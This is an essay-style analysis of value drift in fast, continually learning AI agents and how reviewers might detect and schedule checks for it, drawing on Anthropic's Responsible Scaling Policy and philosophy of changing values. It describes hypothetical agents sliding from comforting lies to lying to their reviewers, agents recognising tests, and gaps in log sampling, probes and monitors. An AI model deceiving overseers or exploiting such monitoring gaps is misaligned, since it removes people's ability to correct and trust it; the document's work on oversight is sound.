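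Each snapshot would contain two things that might have changed, so the researchers should test four combinations:

| | No notes | The agent's latest notes |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | The agent as first approved | Effect of the notes alone |
| Latest weights | Effect of learning alone | The agent as it now is |

If behavior changed only in the agents with notes, the change would come from the notes, as in most existing studies. If agents with the latest weights behaved differently even without notes, the change would be in the weights themselves.

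The tests would also have to measure values separately from obedience. Some would check whether the agent followed a new instruction. Others would give it a choice without instructions, such as whether to report a mistake that nobody else was likely to find. An agent that still followed instructions perfectly but had stopped reporting its mistakes would pass every test in the trading simulation.

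The researchers would need more than one run, since a single lucky refund can change an agent's later behavior. They could start several identical copies, assign some to invoices and others to moral philosophy, and have a frozen copy of each do the same work for comparison. After the run, they could give the copies new tasks for a while and test them again to see whether any change had lasted.

An experiment lasting ten subjective years is feasible, at least on paper. That is about 3.1 billion words, which would take at least four weeks to write at 1,350 tokens a second, the fast setting in AI 2027's computing forecast. Finding a system that can keep learning for that long without losing its skills would be harder. And since the system's starting values would still come largely from imitating human text, Byrnes's warning against extrapolating from language models to brain-like AGI would apply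 to this experiment too, though less strongly than to one in which the weights never changed.

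## Telling drift from learning

Reviewers can compare snapshots to tell whether an agent's judgement has changed. They still have to decide whether the agent has learned something or has come to want something else.

Suppose the Monday agent answers letters from patients and their families for a group of hospitals, and its reviewers approved it as strictly honest. A week later, they show it a letter from a woman whose father has just died, asking whether he was in pain at the end. The records show that he was. The agent says it would tell her he died peacefully, because deceiving users is sometimes kind.

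The agent could have reached this answer in several ways. It may have read studies of bereavement and learned that such details distress relatives for years. It may have thought about why honesty matters and concluded that lies are bad only when they hurt people. Or it may have received warm thanks for comforting replies, come through desire updating to like giving them, and found its reasons afterwards. In every case, it could sincerely cite the studies.

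New facts about grief would point to learning if the earlier agent would have agreed that such facts should matter. A fondness for being thanked would point to drift. The conclusion about why honesty matters is harder to classify because the answer depends on whether the earlier agent valued honesty for its own sake or for its effects.

*AGI and Lock-in* considers how an institution could apply old goals to a changed world, and describes three signs that an AI's values may have drifted after it received new information:

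- **Contradiction.** The original agent stated its values so clearly that any sensible listener would see that the new view conflicts with them.
- **Rejection.** If the original agent heard a limited but faithful summary of the new view, it would be confident that its successor had broken a rule it never wanted broken.
- **Dependence on order.** The new view depends on the order in which the agent met the arguments, or on something else about the process that the agent itself thinks should be irrelevant.

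Each sign suggests a test that reviewers could run, but all of them are grounds for suspicion rather than proof.

### Comparing the new view with the written values

To look for a contradiction, reviewers need a statement of the agent's values written before the week began. They can show outside readers this statement and the new judgement, without the agent's arguments, and ask whether the two conflict. Asking twenty readers separately would show whether the conflict is as obvious as it seems to the reviewers.

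If the statement is "Never cause a user to believe something false, even to spare their feelings", all twenty readers will see that the reply to the daughter breaks it. If it is only "be honest with users", they will probably disagree about the reply, since many people who consider themselves honest tell white lies. The test therefore depends on how precisely the statement is worded, so the reviewers have to do most of their work before the agent starts its week.

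A good statement would include rulings on difficult letters as well as general rules. It could also record what would justify an exception. The agent might write on the first Monday that no discovery about people's feelings could justify a lie. If it later cited studies of grief to justify lying, the reviewers could see that it had already considered and ruled out this kind of reason.

Readers will miss a change that doesn't alter the statement's wording. The agent might come back still saying that it never deceives anyone, but now believe that the daughter is asking for comfort rather than information, so that "he died peacefully" doesn't count as deception. Readers would notice this representation drift only if they compared the agent's rulings on particular letters. They will also miss changes in anything the statement doesn't cover.

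False alarms are possible too. Taken literally, the rule about false beliefs forbids the agent to write a detective story with a misleading clue. An agent that decides such stories are fine has contradicted the rule, but it has hardly drifted, because the rule was a poor description of what it valued.

### Asking the earlier agent

If reviewers can start a fresh copy of the agent as they approved it, they can avoid relying on the wording. They give the copy a short summary of what the later version thinks and ask whether it objects. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests also having limited AI systems search for accurate summaries that would make the copy object, and letting the copy question the later version about its reasoning.

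In the hospital case, the reviewers might say, "You now think it right to tell a grieving daughter that her father died peacefully, when he died in pain." A strictly honest copy would object at once. It would also notice the new definition of deception if the summary described what the agent does, but not if the summary said only that the agent "still never deceives users".

This shows how much power the writer of the summary has. The reviewers could instead have said, "You have learned that painful details can harm relatives for years, so you now leave them with a gentler picture." That might also be accurate, and the copy might approve.

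Searching for the most damaging accurate summary protects reviewers from flattery, but it can also make a sound change look bad. An accurate account of surgery, in which a stranger cuts open an unconscious person, would horrify someone who had never heard of medicine. Suppose each accurate summary of a sound change has a 5% chance (an invented figure) of making the copy object. If the search tries 50 summaries and the outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one objection is about 92%. The copy should therefore hear the later agent's reply before it gives a verdict. The reviewers could also show other copies only one side, to find out how much the verdict depends on the slant.

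A fairer summary won't help if the earlier agent knows too little to judge. The philosopher L. A. Paul writes about transformative experiences, which teach people something they couldn't have learned otherwise and change what they care about. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Transformative Experience*, parenthood is the standard example, and people can't learn from others' testimony what being a parent will be like for them. Corresponding with the bereaved for ten years might be similar. The copy's objection might then be like that of a student who has never held a baby and is sure that no child could come before their career.

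This worry seems more serious for preferences than for rules. The copy may not know what it is like to comfort a thousand grieving families, but it can still know that it meant its rule to hold in exactly such cases. If it objects only because it can't imagine why anyone would think differently, its objection deserves less weight.

Reviewers could also teach the copy some of what its successor knows. *AGI and Lock-in* points out that a newly started judge avoids drift caused by information it doesn't need, but the information it needs could still shift its values. Each lesson makes the copy better informed but also more like the agent it is judging. A copy that relived all ten years would probably agree with its successor, so its agreement wouldn't show whether the successor had learned or drifted.

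The reviewers can still get some evidence by teaching the copy in stages and asking for its verdict after each one. If the copy changes its mind after reading the studies of grief, the later agent has probably learned something. If the studies don't change its mind but hundreds of grateful letters then do, desire updating is a more likely cause.

All of this assumes that the reviewers judged the agent correctly on the first Monday. If the agent was already willing to deceive people and hid this, the copy will approve of its successor.

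### Changing the order of the arguments

To find out whether a view depends on order, reviewers can start many copies of the original agent and give them all the same material in different sequences. Suppose four things seem to have influenced the hospital agent:

- studies in which painful details distressed relatives for years
- letters from relatives who discovered a comforting lie and stopped trusting the hospital
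- an argument that lies are wrong only when they cause harm
- an argument that people are entitled to the truth about their own families

Ten copies for each of the 24 possible orders would make 240, and the repeats would show how much copies vary even when they read everything in the same order. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of the copies that read the studies before the letters end up in favour of the comforting lie, compared with 20% of those that read the letters first. All the copies have the same information by the end. If they agree that the order shouldn't matter, the agent's new view is partly an accident of what it read first, and the reviewers have little reason to treat it as a discovery.

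If all 240 copies favour the lie, the view doesn't depend on order, but it could still be drift. The copies share a reward function, and if that function rewards thanks, it might push them all toward the lie. The test also covers only the material the reviewers selected. They could never repeat it on the agent's whole ten years, because each rerun would take a week, and even ten items have more than 3.6 million possible orders.

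An obvious objection is that sound learning can depend on order as well. A perfect reasoner's wouldn't. By the rules of probability, its confidence in a claim H after seeing evidence A and B is given by:

P(H | A and B) = P(H) × P(A and B | H) / P(A and B)

The order of the evidence does not appear in this formula. But temporal difference learning, the simple rule for updating desires, does depend on order. Say the agent tells twenty comforting lies, of which ten bring thanks (a reward of 1) and ten are discovered and bring complaints (a reward of 0). With a learning rate of 0.1, a starting value of zero and nothing of value to follow, the agent will value such lies at about 0.23 if the thanks all came first and about 0.65 if the complaints did. So the desires of any agent that learns this way will depend somewhat on order, even when nothing has gone wrong.

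The order in which an agent sees material should sometimes affect what it concludes. Suppose an agent spends a week reading letters about lies in medical care, and halfway through, a new law gives families access to medical records. More lies would then come to light, and the agent would be right to give the later letters more weight. Some ideas also make sense only after others, which is why schools teach algebra before calculus.

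*AGI and Lock-in* partly answers this by counting only the factors that the agent considers irrelevant. A student who had started with calculus would say that the order mattered and ask to begin again. But a drifted agent could make a similar claim, perhaps that nobody can understand the case for comforting lies until they have worked with the bereaved. To prevent this, reviewers could ask fresh copies of the agent, before they read anything, which differences should be irrelevant. The copies could also advise on how to brief further copies and then discuss their conclusions with each other. According to *AGI and Lock-in*, this process would probably reduce arbitrariness a lot, but might not remove it.

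### When the tests disagree

The combination of results can tell reviewers more than any one of them. These are some of the patterns they might see with the hospital agent:

| Conflicts with the written values? | Does the earlier copy object? | Does it depend on order? | A likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Drift with a steady cause, such as a reward for thanks |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Drift that began with an accident of experience |
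| Yes | No | No | The agent has learned, and the written rule was stricter than its real values |
| No | Yes | No | The statement left a gap, or the agent has redefined a word |
| No | No | Yes | The original values did not settle the question |
| No | No | No | Learning, or drift that all the tests missed |

Reviewers could try to separate the agent's beliefs from its desires more directly. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that an institution with complicated goals might appoint a central interpreter, then check that its other systems intend to do what the interpreter wants. This involves checking whether each system can predict the interpreter's rulings and whether it is motivated to follow them.

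Here, the reviewers could act as the interpreter and ask the agent to predict their ruling on the daughter's letter. If it wrongly predicts that they would approve of the lie, it has a false belief, which they can correct by telling the agent their actual ruling. If it correctly predicts that they would forbid the lie but would tell the lie anyway, the problem is its motivation. That is harder for reviewers to check than the prediction, which they can compare with their ruling.

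An agent that really wanted to follow the interpreter would also ask about any case it was unsure of. But the Monday agent would wait about three subjective weeks for a reply that took an hour.

Value drift also includes changes that the overseers wouldn't accept, so they can forbid the comforting lie even if every copy of the earlier agent endorses it.

If the results stay unclear, the agent still has to answer the daughter. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that an institution worried about drift could choose an option that isn't ideal but is certainly not catastrophic. The agent might say that the records describe her father's last days and ask whether she wants the details.

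### Small changes that add up

A fresh copy from last Monday may be able to judge this week's change well but not where the changes are heading. The blogger Scott Alexander illustrates the problem in *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* with a story about Gandhi. Gandhi refuses a million dollars to take a pill that would turn him into an unstoppable murderer, because he doesn't want people to die. He then accepts the same amount to take a pill that would make him only 1% less reluctant to murder, because he would still be a pacifist and could give the money to charity.

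The original Gandhi might want to stop after five pills, with 95% of his reluctance left. But the 95% Gandhi decides whether to take the sixth, and he cares slightly less about pacifism. If each Gandhi is comfortable with losing at most five more points, the 95% Gandhi will go down to 90%, the 90% Gandhi to 85%, and so on. After twenty rounds, no reluctance is left, although every Gandhi approved of the next one.

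The hospital agent could change in the same way. In the first week, it starts leaving out painful details unless a relative asks for them. In the second, it stops correcting relatives who wrongly believe that a death was peaceful. By the end of the third, it will tell the daughter that her father felt no pain. By the end of the fourth, it will tell a frightened patient that an operation is safer than it is, so that he won't refuse it. In the fifth, it falsely tells its reviewers that it has stopped doing all this, to keep them from worrying. Each version might accept the next as a small, reasonable adjustment, but the original agent would never have agreed to lie to its reviewers.

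Reviewers can catch this by also asking the original agent, though it becomes a worse judge over time. After ten weeks, it is a hundred subjective years behind and may object to things simply because it doesn't understand them. It makes sense to ask both versions because last Monday's copy knows more about the circumstances and the original can reveal how far the agent has moved in total.

Alexander's remedy is a "Schelling fence", a stopping point that may be arbitrary but is agreed on in advance by everyone. Gandhi could give his most treasured possessions to a friend, who would destroy them if Gandhi took a sixth pill. The 95% Gandhi would want to set up a new fence at 90%, but the old one would still bind him. Reviewers could similarly decide at the start to stop the agent if it ever deceives them, whatever reasons it gives and whatever last Monday's copy thinks of them. The reviewers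 must control the fence, because an agent that could move it might do so by another small and reasonable step.

A mind's values can drift without any outside incentive. Stuart Armstrong (2013), in *Mahatma Armstrong*, imagines that he wants to be more altruistic and can edit his own motives. The more altruistic Armstrong extends his concern to animals, and later versions of him extend it to all living things and finally to everything that exists. The seventh Armstrong notices that animals eat each other and destroy valuable rocks, and concludes that he should wipe out all life and leave the remaining objects in peace.

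Armstrong says only that this could happen, not that it would. He argues that people may trust the person they want to be to do the right things, but can't trust that person to want to become the right person in turn. He doesn't consider the seventh Armstrong's values any better for having developed out of the first's, because he thinks torture could make him accept almost any values, and those would have developed out of his own too. If his later values conflict sharply with his initial ones, he wants to keep the initial ones.

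It is less clear how to turn this into a rule. A commenter on Armstrong's post imagines showing an AI the whole sequence as an example of what to avoid. The AI asks which step was the first forbidden one. The human isn't smart enough to say and asks the AI for an upgrade, and the AI then asks which upgrades are safe.

Another commenter thinks the strangeness of the final view is no reason to reject it, because the first Armstrong hasn't been through the arguments and his own values might have implications just as strange. Reviewers should therefore look for a bad argument in the sequence. It contains some, such as the move from "the boundary between living and non-living things is unclear" to "everything deserves equal concern". But an agent with ten years to prepare could probably produce a chain of arguments whose flaw no reviewer could find. A ban on lying to reviewers would at least stay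 in force while they checked the arguments.

### Whether the earlier self should win

Even a reviewer who could measure every change perfectly would have to decide which version of the agent to side with. Derek Parfit describes a human case of this kind in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), and *Parfit and the Russians* quotes the opening of the case. A young Russian in the nineteenth century will inherit vast estates in a few years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that only his wife can revoke, and he makes her promise not to revoke it even if he asks her to.

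Futility Closet's *Persons and Promises* (2016) recounts the rest of the story. The young man tells his wife that if he loses his ideals, she should regard her husband "only as his corrupted later self". She promises. His ideals fade, and when he inherits the land, he asks her to revoke the document and says he releases her from her promise. She believes no one can release her, because the man she made the promise to no longer exists.

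In a story by Derek Parfit, a young Russian nobleman plans to give away the land he will inherit, and he asks his wife to hold him to that plan even if he later changes his mind. Reviewers are in a similar position to the wife if an agent asks them on Monday to keep it honest, even if it later changes its mind, and tells them a week later that it no longer cares about honesty. The story gives them a reason to side with the earlier agent, which foresaw the disagreement and said in advance whose wishes should count. Reviewers could ask the agent for such an instruction at every check-in.

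But we know from the story that the young man's ideals fade, whereas the reviewers don't know whether their agent's have. Suppose he had instead discovered that the gift would make the peasants liable for the estate's enormous debts. He might then ask his wife to revoke the document for the sake of the ideals he had when he signed it, and she would serve the young man badly by refusing.

Sympathy for the young man may also depend on his ideals. If a young slaveholder worried that he would grow soft with age and made his wife promise never to let him free anyone, the arrangement would be the same, but most people would side with the older man. If so, which values are better matters much more than which came first.

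Paul's work gives another reason why it is hard to appeal to the earlier self. *Effective altruism and transformative experience* (Sebo and Paul, 2019) separates two problems with such decisions. When someone's own experience is part of what they are choosing, they can't predict how good the outcome will be before they have had the experience. It is also unclear, when they can foresee that the choice will change their preferences, whether a rational decision should rest only on the preferences they have beforehand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* mentions Edna Ullmann-Margalit's earlier, more drastic view that big decisions aren't subject to rationality at all, because they tend to transform the person who makes them.

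Reviewers don't have to rely on prediction as much as a prospective parent does, because they can put one copy of the agent through the experience, keep another as it was, and talk to both. This doesn't tell them whose preferences should count, because each copy will usually prefer its own values and so neither is neutral.

It would help to have a third party who could settle the matter. On a popular view in metaethics (the study of what moral judgements are and what could make them true), what is valuable for a person depends on what they would value if they knew all the relevant facts and had thought everything through. The reviewers could then say that the agent had learned if its values had moved towards those of this idealised version of itself, and drifted if they had moved away.

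The problem is that there are many ways to idealise someone. Suppose a hospice doctor writes a memoir that is accurate in every detail, and nearly everyone who reads it ends up convinced that comforting lies are kind. An idealised agent that has read everything has read this book, so the reviewers still have to ask whether the book taught its readers something or merely converted them.

The agent could choose its own procedure for becoming ideal, but then the reviewers would need to know which version of the agent gets to choose. The present agent may be confused or mistaken about which procedure to use. Leaving the choice to the idealised agent is circular, and its approval is a very weak test, because someone who has been brainwashed may well approve of brainwashing. A mind that knew everything might also be so unlike the original agent that its approval of something incomprehensible would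 carry little authority.

Defenders of the view can reply that different procedures might give similar answers, or at least overlap enough to be useful. Perhaps half of the agent's idealised versions would tell the daughter that her father died peacefully and half wouldn't, but none would lie to patients to sell more operations. Reviewers could then reject with some confidence any change that every reasonable procedure rules out. Where the procedures give different answers, there may be no fact about what the agent "really" values, and somebody will have to choose between those answers.

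### The risk of preserving mistakes

The strongest reason to allow some changes is that present values are probably wrong somewhere. In many places, people once thought it was a father's duty to beat his wife and children. If reviewers at the time had approved an agent with that belief and then restored its values whenever they changed, they would have preserved the belief. All three signs of drift might have appeared when the agent changed its mind. The new view would have contradicted its stated values, the earlier version would have objected, and the change might have depended on whose story the agent heard first.

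Two commenters on Armstrong's post raise this problem. One compares his argument to that of an eighteenth-century white man who opposes rights for black people because rights for women might come next. The other notes that if people could veto any change they now find objectionable, convinced racists would never become less racist, however much they learned. As a compromise, this commenter suggests allowing only two or three steps away from a person's present values, with the option of changing the limit later.

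*AGI and Lock-in* warns that very stable institutions could threaten humanity's whole future if their values were badly chosen and too inflexible, but it also argues that some stability may be essential if humane values and liberal democracy are to survive. The methods it describes for preventing drift would also suppress changes that come from reflection and learning, though the paper expresses hope that many people would want to allow such changes. An institution could even keep an incoherent set of values stable indefinitely by preventing anyone from making progress in philosophy.

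An agent can argue for a new view without acting on it, so reviewers don't have to settle this in general. The hospital agent could propose allowing comforting lies and keep to the old rule in the meantime. If the proposal is sound, some grieving relatives will get a more painful answer than they should have, but if it is unsound, the agent will have deceived nobody. Waiting is therefore attractive when the old rule does little harm, but much less so when the rule is something like a father's duty to beat his children.

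The agent that made the proposal also changes during the wait. If the reviewers took eight weeks and left the agent running, it would be eighty subjective years older by the time they answered. By then it might have abandoned the idea, or be unable to imagine having thought otherwise.

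## How often to check and what a check can find

Each check takes reviewers' time and interrupts the agent's work, but longer gaps between checks leave a drifted agent in use for longer. A simple model with invented numbers can illustrate how to balance these concerns.

Picture one of the agent's values as a point on a line, with zero as the position the reviewers approved. The point takes small random steps in either direction (a random walk). Its variance, the average squared distance from zero, grows by σ² per subjective year. Each check costs c and puts the value back to zero. Between checks, drift does damage at a rate of h times the variance, which comes to hσ²T²/2 over an interval of T subjective years. The average cost is therefore:

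cost per subjective year = c/T + hσ²T/2

Longer intervals lower the first term and raise the second. The total is smallest when the two are equal:

T = √(2c/(hσ²))

If c is 1 and hσ² is 0.5, the best interval between checks is two subjective years. For the Monday agent, that is about 1.4 calendar days, or five checks a week. The average cost is then 1 per subjective year. With weekly checks it is 2.6, nearly all of it from drift.

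The interval doesn't have to be exact. Checking every year or every four years gives a loss of 1.25, a quarter more than the best schedule. This helps because studies of people give only a rough idea of σ, and nobody has measured h.

The formula also assumes that a drifted agent does damage at its own speed, but some agents can't. If an agent makes only one recommendation each morning, however long it thinks, damage builds up by the calendar day, and the best calendar interval shrinks only with the square root of the speed-up factor. If the best interval at human speed were two years, the Monday agent would need a check every 32 days. But in that time it would go through about 46 years at its own speed, and the model simply assumes that reviewers could still restore its values.

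### Harm that cannot be undone

Minimising an average loss makes little sense if one bad episode could be irreversible. Reviewers could instead limit the chance that the agent's values go out of bounds. If σ is 1 and the agent becomes dangerous when the value is more than 3 units from zero, the chance that it is out of bounds is about 0.3% after one subjective year and 34% after ten, more than a hundred times as high.

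Even these figures are too low when the harm is irreversible, because they leave out cases where the value went out of bounds and came back before the check. The chance that it was out of bounds at some point is about twice as high, at 0.5% for one year and 68% for ten.

Small risks also add up. With one check per subjective year, the Monday agent goes through 520 intervals in a calendar year. With a 0.5% risk of a dangerous episode in each interval, the chance of at least one during the year is about 94%. To reduce that chance to 1%, reviewers would have to check about every seven hours, or every five subjective months.

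So little extra checking adds so much safety because a random walk made of small steps almost never goes far in a short time. But a mind might change in larger jumps, as with the imagined AGI that read a philosophy book and stopped valuing people above rocks. More frequent checks can shorten the time the agent spends acting on a jump, but they can't prevent it.

### Drift in one direction

An agent's values might also move steadily in one direction, for example because a loophole in its reward function keeps rewarding the same bad habit. If the value moves μ units a year on top of its random steps, the average cost increases by hμ²T²/3. The table uses the same numbers as before, with μ = σ = 1 and h = 0.5.

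| | Random drift only | Random and steady drift |
|---|---|---|
| Best interval | 2 subjective years (1.4 days) | 1.2 subjective years (21 hours) |
| Average cost with weekly checks | 2.6 | 19.3 |
| Chance of being out of bounds after one year | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| Chance of being out of bounds after ten years | 34% | 99% |

Steady drift shortens the best interval by less than half, but it makes checking late far worse, because steps in the same direction never cancel out. With steady drift alone, the best interval is ∛(3c/(2hμ²)), which is about 1.4 subjective years here.

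Reviewers can look for steady drift by recording which way they correct the agent at each check. If the movement were random, ten corrections in a row would go in the same direction only about one time in 500.

### What reliability engineers would ask

Reliability engineers have a similar problem with equipment that can fail without anyone noticing. A hospital's standby generator may break months before the next power cut, and only a test will reveal the fault. If faults occur at a low constant rate λ and the generator is tested at intervals of T, a fault will on average have existed for T/2 when a test finds it. The generator is therefore out of order for about λT/2 of the time.

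The same calculation works for sudden changes. If the Monday agent had a 2% chance per subjective year of a harmful jump, weekly checks would leave it with the wrong values about 10% of the time. Checks every two subjective years would reduce this to 2%.

Engineers also ask how long a fault can be detected before it causes a failure. An inspector may be able to see a crack in an aircraft part for months before the part breaks, so the gap between inspections has to be shorter than that. The imagined hospital agent took about forty subjective years to go from leaving out painful details to lying to its reviewers. Weekly reviewers would have several chances to notice that change, but they might have none if it took only five subjective years.

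Checks can also miss drift. Suppose each check has only a 50% chance of finding drift, and missed drift stays until a later check finds it. The best interval between checks in the original example then falls from 2 subjective years to about 1.15, and the average cost rises from 1 to 1.73. A check that cost twice as much but never missed drift would bring the average cost down to 1.41, so in this example reviewers should pay for a better check before paying for more frequent ones.

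This calculation overstates the benefit of repeated checks because it treats each one as an independent chance to find the problem. Pressing the button on a smoke alarm tests the battery and the siren but may not test the smoke sensor, so someone could press it every day without discovering that the sensor was broken. Similarly, reviewers who ask about honesty every day but never about cruelty can keep missing a change in the agent's attitude to cruelty.

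A thorough check also takes time, and the operators should pause the agent during the check. Otherwise, the result will already be out of date when they get it.

### Reading what the agent wrote

The most obvious way to find out what happened during the week is to read the record. If the agent thinks at 150 words a minute, roughly the pace of speech, for 16 hours of each subjective day, it produces about 526 million words in ten subjective years. One person reading 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week would need about 880 weeks to read them, so the reviewers would need about 880 full-time readers to keep up. If the agent thinks at AI 2027's pace of ten words a second without breaks, they would need more than 5,000.

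Ten readers could get through about 1% of the record, or 6,000 passages of 1,000 words each. This is enough to find a habit: if one passage in every thousand showed the agent deceiving someone, a random sample of that size would almost certainly include at least one example. But if the agent had deceived people in only ten passages all week, the readers would have about an 11% chance of seeing any of them. Even if none of the 6,000 passages showed deception, the full record could easily contain a couple of hundred that did.

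Software can select which of the agents' actions people review. *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (Soni, 2026) reports that in August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time. The company screened every action before the agent carried it out, and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or roughly 21,000 in a month. If a person spent five minutes on each blocked decision, ten or eleven people could review them all.

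According to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026), Anthropic also has a system that examines some records afterwards and flags one or two cases in 1,000. The company judges its oversight by coverage, latency and escalation rate, which are roughly how much it monitors, how quickly it does so, and how often something goes to further review. Latency would matter most for the Monday agent because it can do a lot in an hour.

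Screening checks for bad actions, but an agent whose values have changed may not take any for a long time. Reviewers therefore also need ways to examine the agent's values.

### Test questions, interviews and internals

Fixed test questions make it easy to compare one week with the next, but detecting a small change takes many questions. Suppose the agent's rate of dishonest answers rises from 2% to 4%. Reviewers would need about 1,100 questions in each test to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the usual 5% significance level. The agent could answer them quickly, but a person who spent three minutes marking each answer would need 55 hours per test.

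The design of the questions also affects the result. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* summarises advice on safety tests that Anthropic published in November 2026. Scores can change depending on whether questions are multiple-choice or open-ended, and even on how the possible answers are arranged. Reviewers who changed the format between two Mondays might therefore mistake its effect for drift.

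Anthropic also warned against judging safety by how often a model refuses requests. A model that refuses every question about suicide might score well while failing to help someone in danger. The hospital agent could get a perfect score for honesty by refusing to answer grieving relatives. A model that handles the first message of a conversation well may also respond badly by the fifth, so reviewers need some tests that are whole conversations. An agent may also recognise a test and behave well until it is over. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, warns that AI may become increasingly able to detect and manipulate testing.

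Interviews are better for finding problems that nobody thought to put in a test. A reviewer who hears the agent call a reply "kind" can ask whether it would still be kind if the family found out the truth. But at full speed, the agent would have almost an hour and a half of subjective time to prepare its answer in the ten seconds the reviewer takes to ask the question, so the operators should slow it to human speed for the interview. They could also interview several copies separately and compare their accounts, though copies with the same memories might give the same prepared answer.

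A persuasive agent could also change an interviewer's mind. Interviewers could reduce this risk by writing down beforehand which answers would make them stop the agent. Otherwise, they may hear a worrying answer, find the explanation reasonable and forget that they would have objected an hour earlier.

Inspecting the agent's internals would, in principle, let reviewers rely less on what it tells them. One difficulty is the amount of material. If a humanlike mind revised its picture of the world five times a second, the Monday agent would make about 1.6 billion revisions in a week. Nobody could look at them one by one, and the revisions wouldn't have labels such as "honesty" or "harm".

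A more practical approach might be to train a probe, a small program that recognises a particular pattern in the agent's internal activity. Reviewers could train one on Monday to detect when the agent believes it is saying something false. But the agent's concepts may change during the week, and the probe could then stop working without warning. Before relying on it again, the reviewers would have to retest it on statements that the agent clearly knew to be true or false. Even a reliable probe for lying wouldn't detect the drift in an agent that had sincerely come to value the wrong things.

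### AI reviewers

An AI reviewer could read at the agent's speed. A reviewer running 520 times as fast as a person would finish the 526 million words in just under three days. By then, it would have done as much reading as a person could do in four years without stopping, and it might have drifted too. The material could affect it, just as political writing changed some language models' answers to survey questions.

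A thousand fresh copies of the reviewer could instead split the work. Each would read for about 35 subjective hours, or about four minutes of real time, and then be discarded. None would have much time to drift. But each would see less than four days of the agent's life, so a change spread over ten years might look normal to all of them. To catch such a change, other copies would have to compare passages from the beginning, middle and end of the week.

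*AGI and Lock-in* generalises this idea. To minimise drift, an institution could take power away from systems that have acted and learned for a long time and give more control to those that have changed little. A fresh supervisor might not know enough to judge every action, but it could still block catastrophic ones. For example, it may not know whether a gentle letter was right for a particular family, but it can see that the hospital agent is about to falsify a medical record. It can also check the agent's outputs without engaging deeply with everything that led up to them, so the agent has less opportunity to persuade it.

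*AGI and Lock-in* suggests handling effectively random drift by having many systems with slightly different backgrounds judge the same question and accepting the majority's verdict. If nine reviewers each had an independent 10% chance of reaching the wrong verdict, the majority would be wrong less than once in a thousand times. But AI reviewers built from the same model will probably share many of their mistakes. If all nine are wrong about the same 10% of cases, the majority is also wrong 10% of the time.

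People therefore have to test the AI reviewers, which takes much less time than doing the whole review themselves. They could plant 100 known lies in the record and count how many the reviewers find. Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that OpenAI has done something similar, testing its monitoring systems on recorded and simulated incidents, including attempts by advanced agents to evade or disable the monitoring. In its November advice, Anthropic likewise recommends checking AI graders against human experts. If the reviewers found 90 of the 100 lies, people could use that detection rate to plan the review schedule, but it would apply only to the kinds of lie they had thought to plant.

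The developer may also have a commercial reason to accept a reassuring result. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that the company had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. A developer would find it harder to overrule outside reviewers like these, but they would not read any faster than other reviewers.

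### What should start a check

A schedule based on dates is easy to plan, but reviewers could also let the agent's activity determine when they check it.

| Trigger | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar date | People can book time and prepare | Doubling the agent's speed doubles the experience between checks |
| Subjective time | Adjusts automatically for speed | Treats dull and disturbing work alike |
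| Amount learned | Closer to a likely cause of drift | A small but important change to a goal may barely register |
| Entry into a new subject | Can stop the agent before it reads something unsettling | Someone has to decide what counts as new |

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has used more than one of these kinds of trigger. The policy covers the capabilities and risks of the company's models, not value drift in a single running agent, but it shows how hard it can be to schedule checks by anything other than calendar time.

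In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to evaluate its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and also every three months. Effective compute is roughly how much computing power it would have taken to train an equally capable model without improved training methods. The three-month rule was meant to catch improvements from later adjustments and new tools.

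Anthropic also aimed to set its alarms early, with a sixfold safety margin. A model that came just short of setting off an alarm could then grow fourfold before the next evaluation and still have a 1.5-fold margin while that evaluation took place.

Reviewers of the Monday agent could also use an early alarm if they planned to correct the agent only when it had moved too far. Suppose they check it every subjective year and the danger limit is 3, as before. An agent just short of the alarm level has about a 16% chance of being past the danger limit at the next check if the alarm is set at 2, and about a 2% chance if it is set at 1.

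In an October 2024 note on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it had finished its latest evaluations three days later than its own rules allowed. It extended the interval between evaluations to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality work. It also admitted that it had not explicitly designed its evaluations in one domain around the sixfold margin, and that it couldn't confidently predict such margins with its techniques.

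*Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a post criticizing the 2024 changes, called the new timing rule weaker. It argued that Anthropic should have promised a full assessment at least every six months, instead of promising to check "routinely" whether one was due. This criticism has merit because a rule that depends on someone remembering to look can fail without anyone breaking it. But a deadline can also make people rush and do a poor assessment.

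The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still used both triggers, a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months' worth of later improvements. Anthropic said it counted those improvements in calendar time because it had no more precise way to measure their effect. Reviewers who wanted to schedule checks by how much an agent had learned would have the same problem.

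Anthropic replaced this system in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the company's commitment to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and any internal ones that it judged to pose significant extra risks. Under the version in force since July 2026, Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. It has 30 days to publish one after judging that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds. The timing rules no longer mention a fourfold increase in compute.

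Anthropic thus kept the time-based schedule but replaced a numerical trigger with its own judgement. Judgement can account for dangers that a compute figure doesn't reflect, but only if someone notices them, and the company decides for itself what counts as significant. Thirty days would also be far too long for the Monday agent.

A trigger has to pause such a fast agent automatically. If the system only sent an alert and a reviewer answered in ten minutes, the agent would have more than three and a half subjective days to keep reading the philosophy book that set off the alert.

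Reviewers may also want to make their checks hard to predict, so that the agent can't prepare for them. In the original example, choosing each interval at random between one and three subjective years, instead of always waiting two, raises the average cost by only about 4%.

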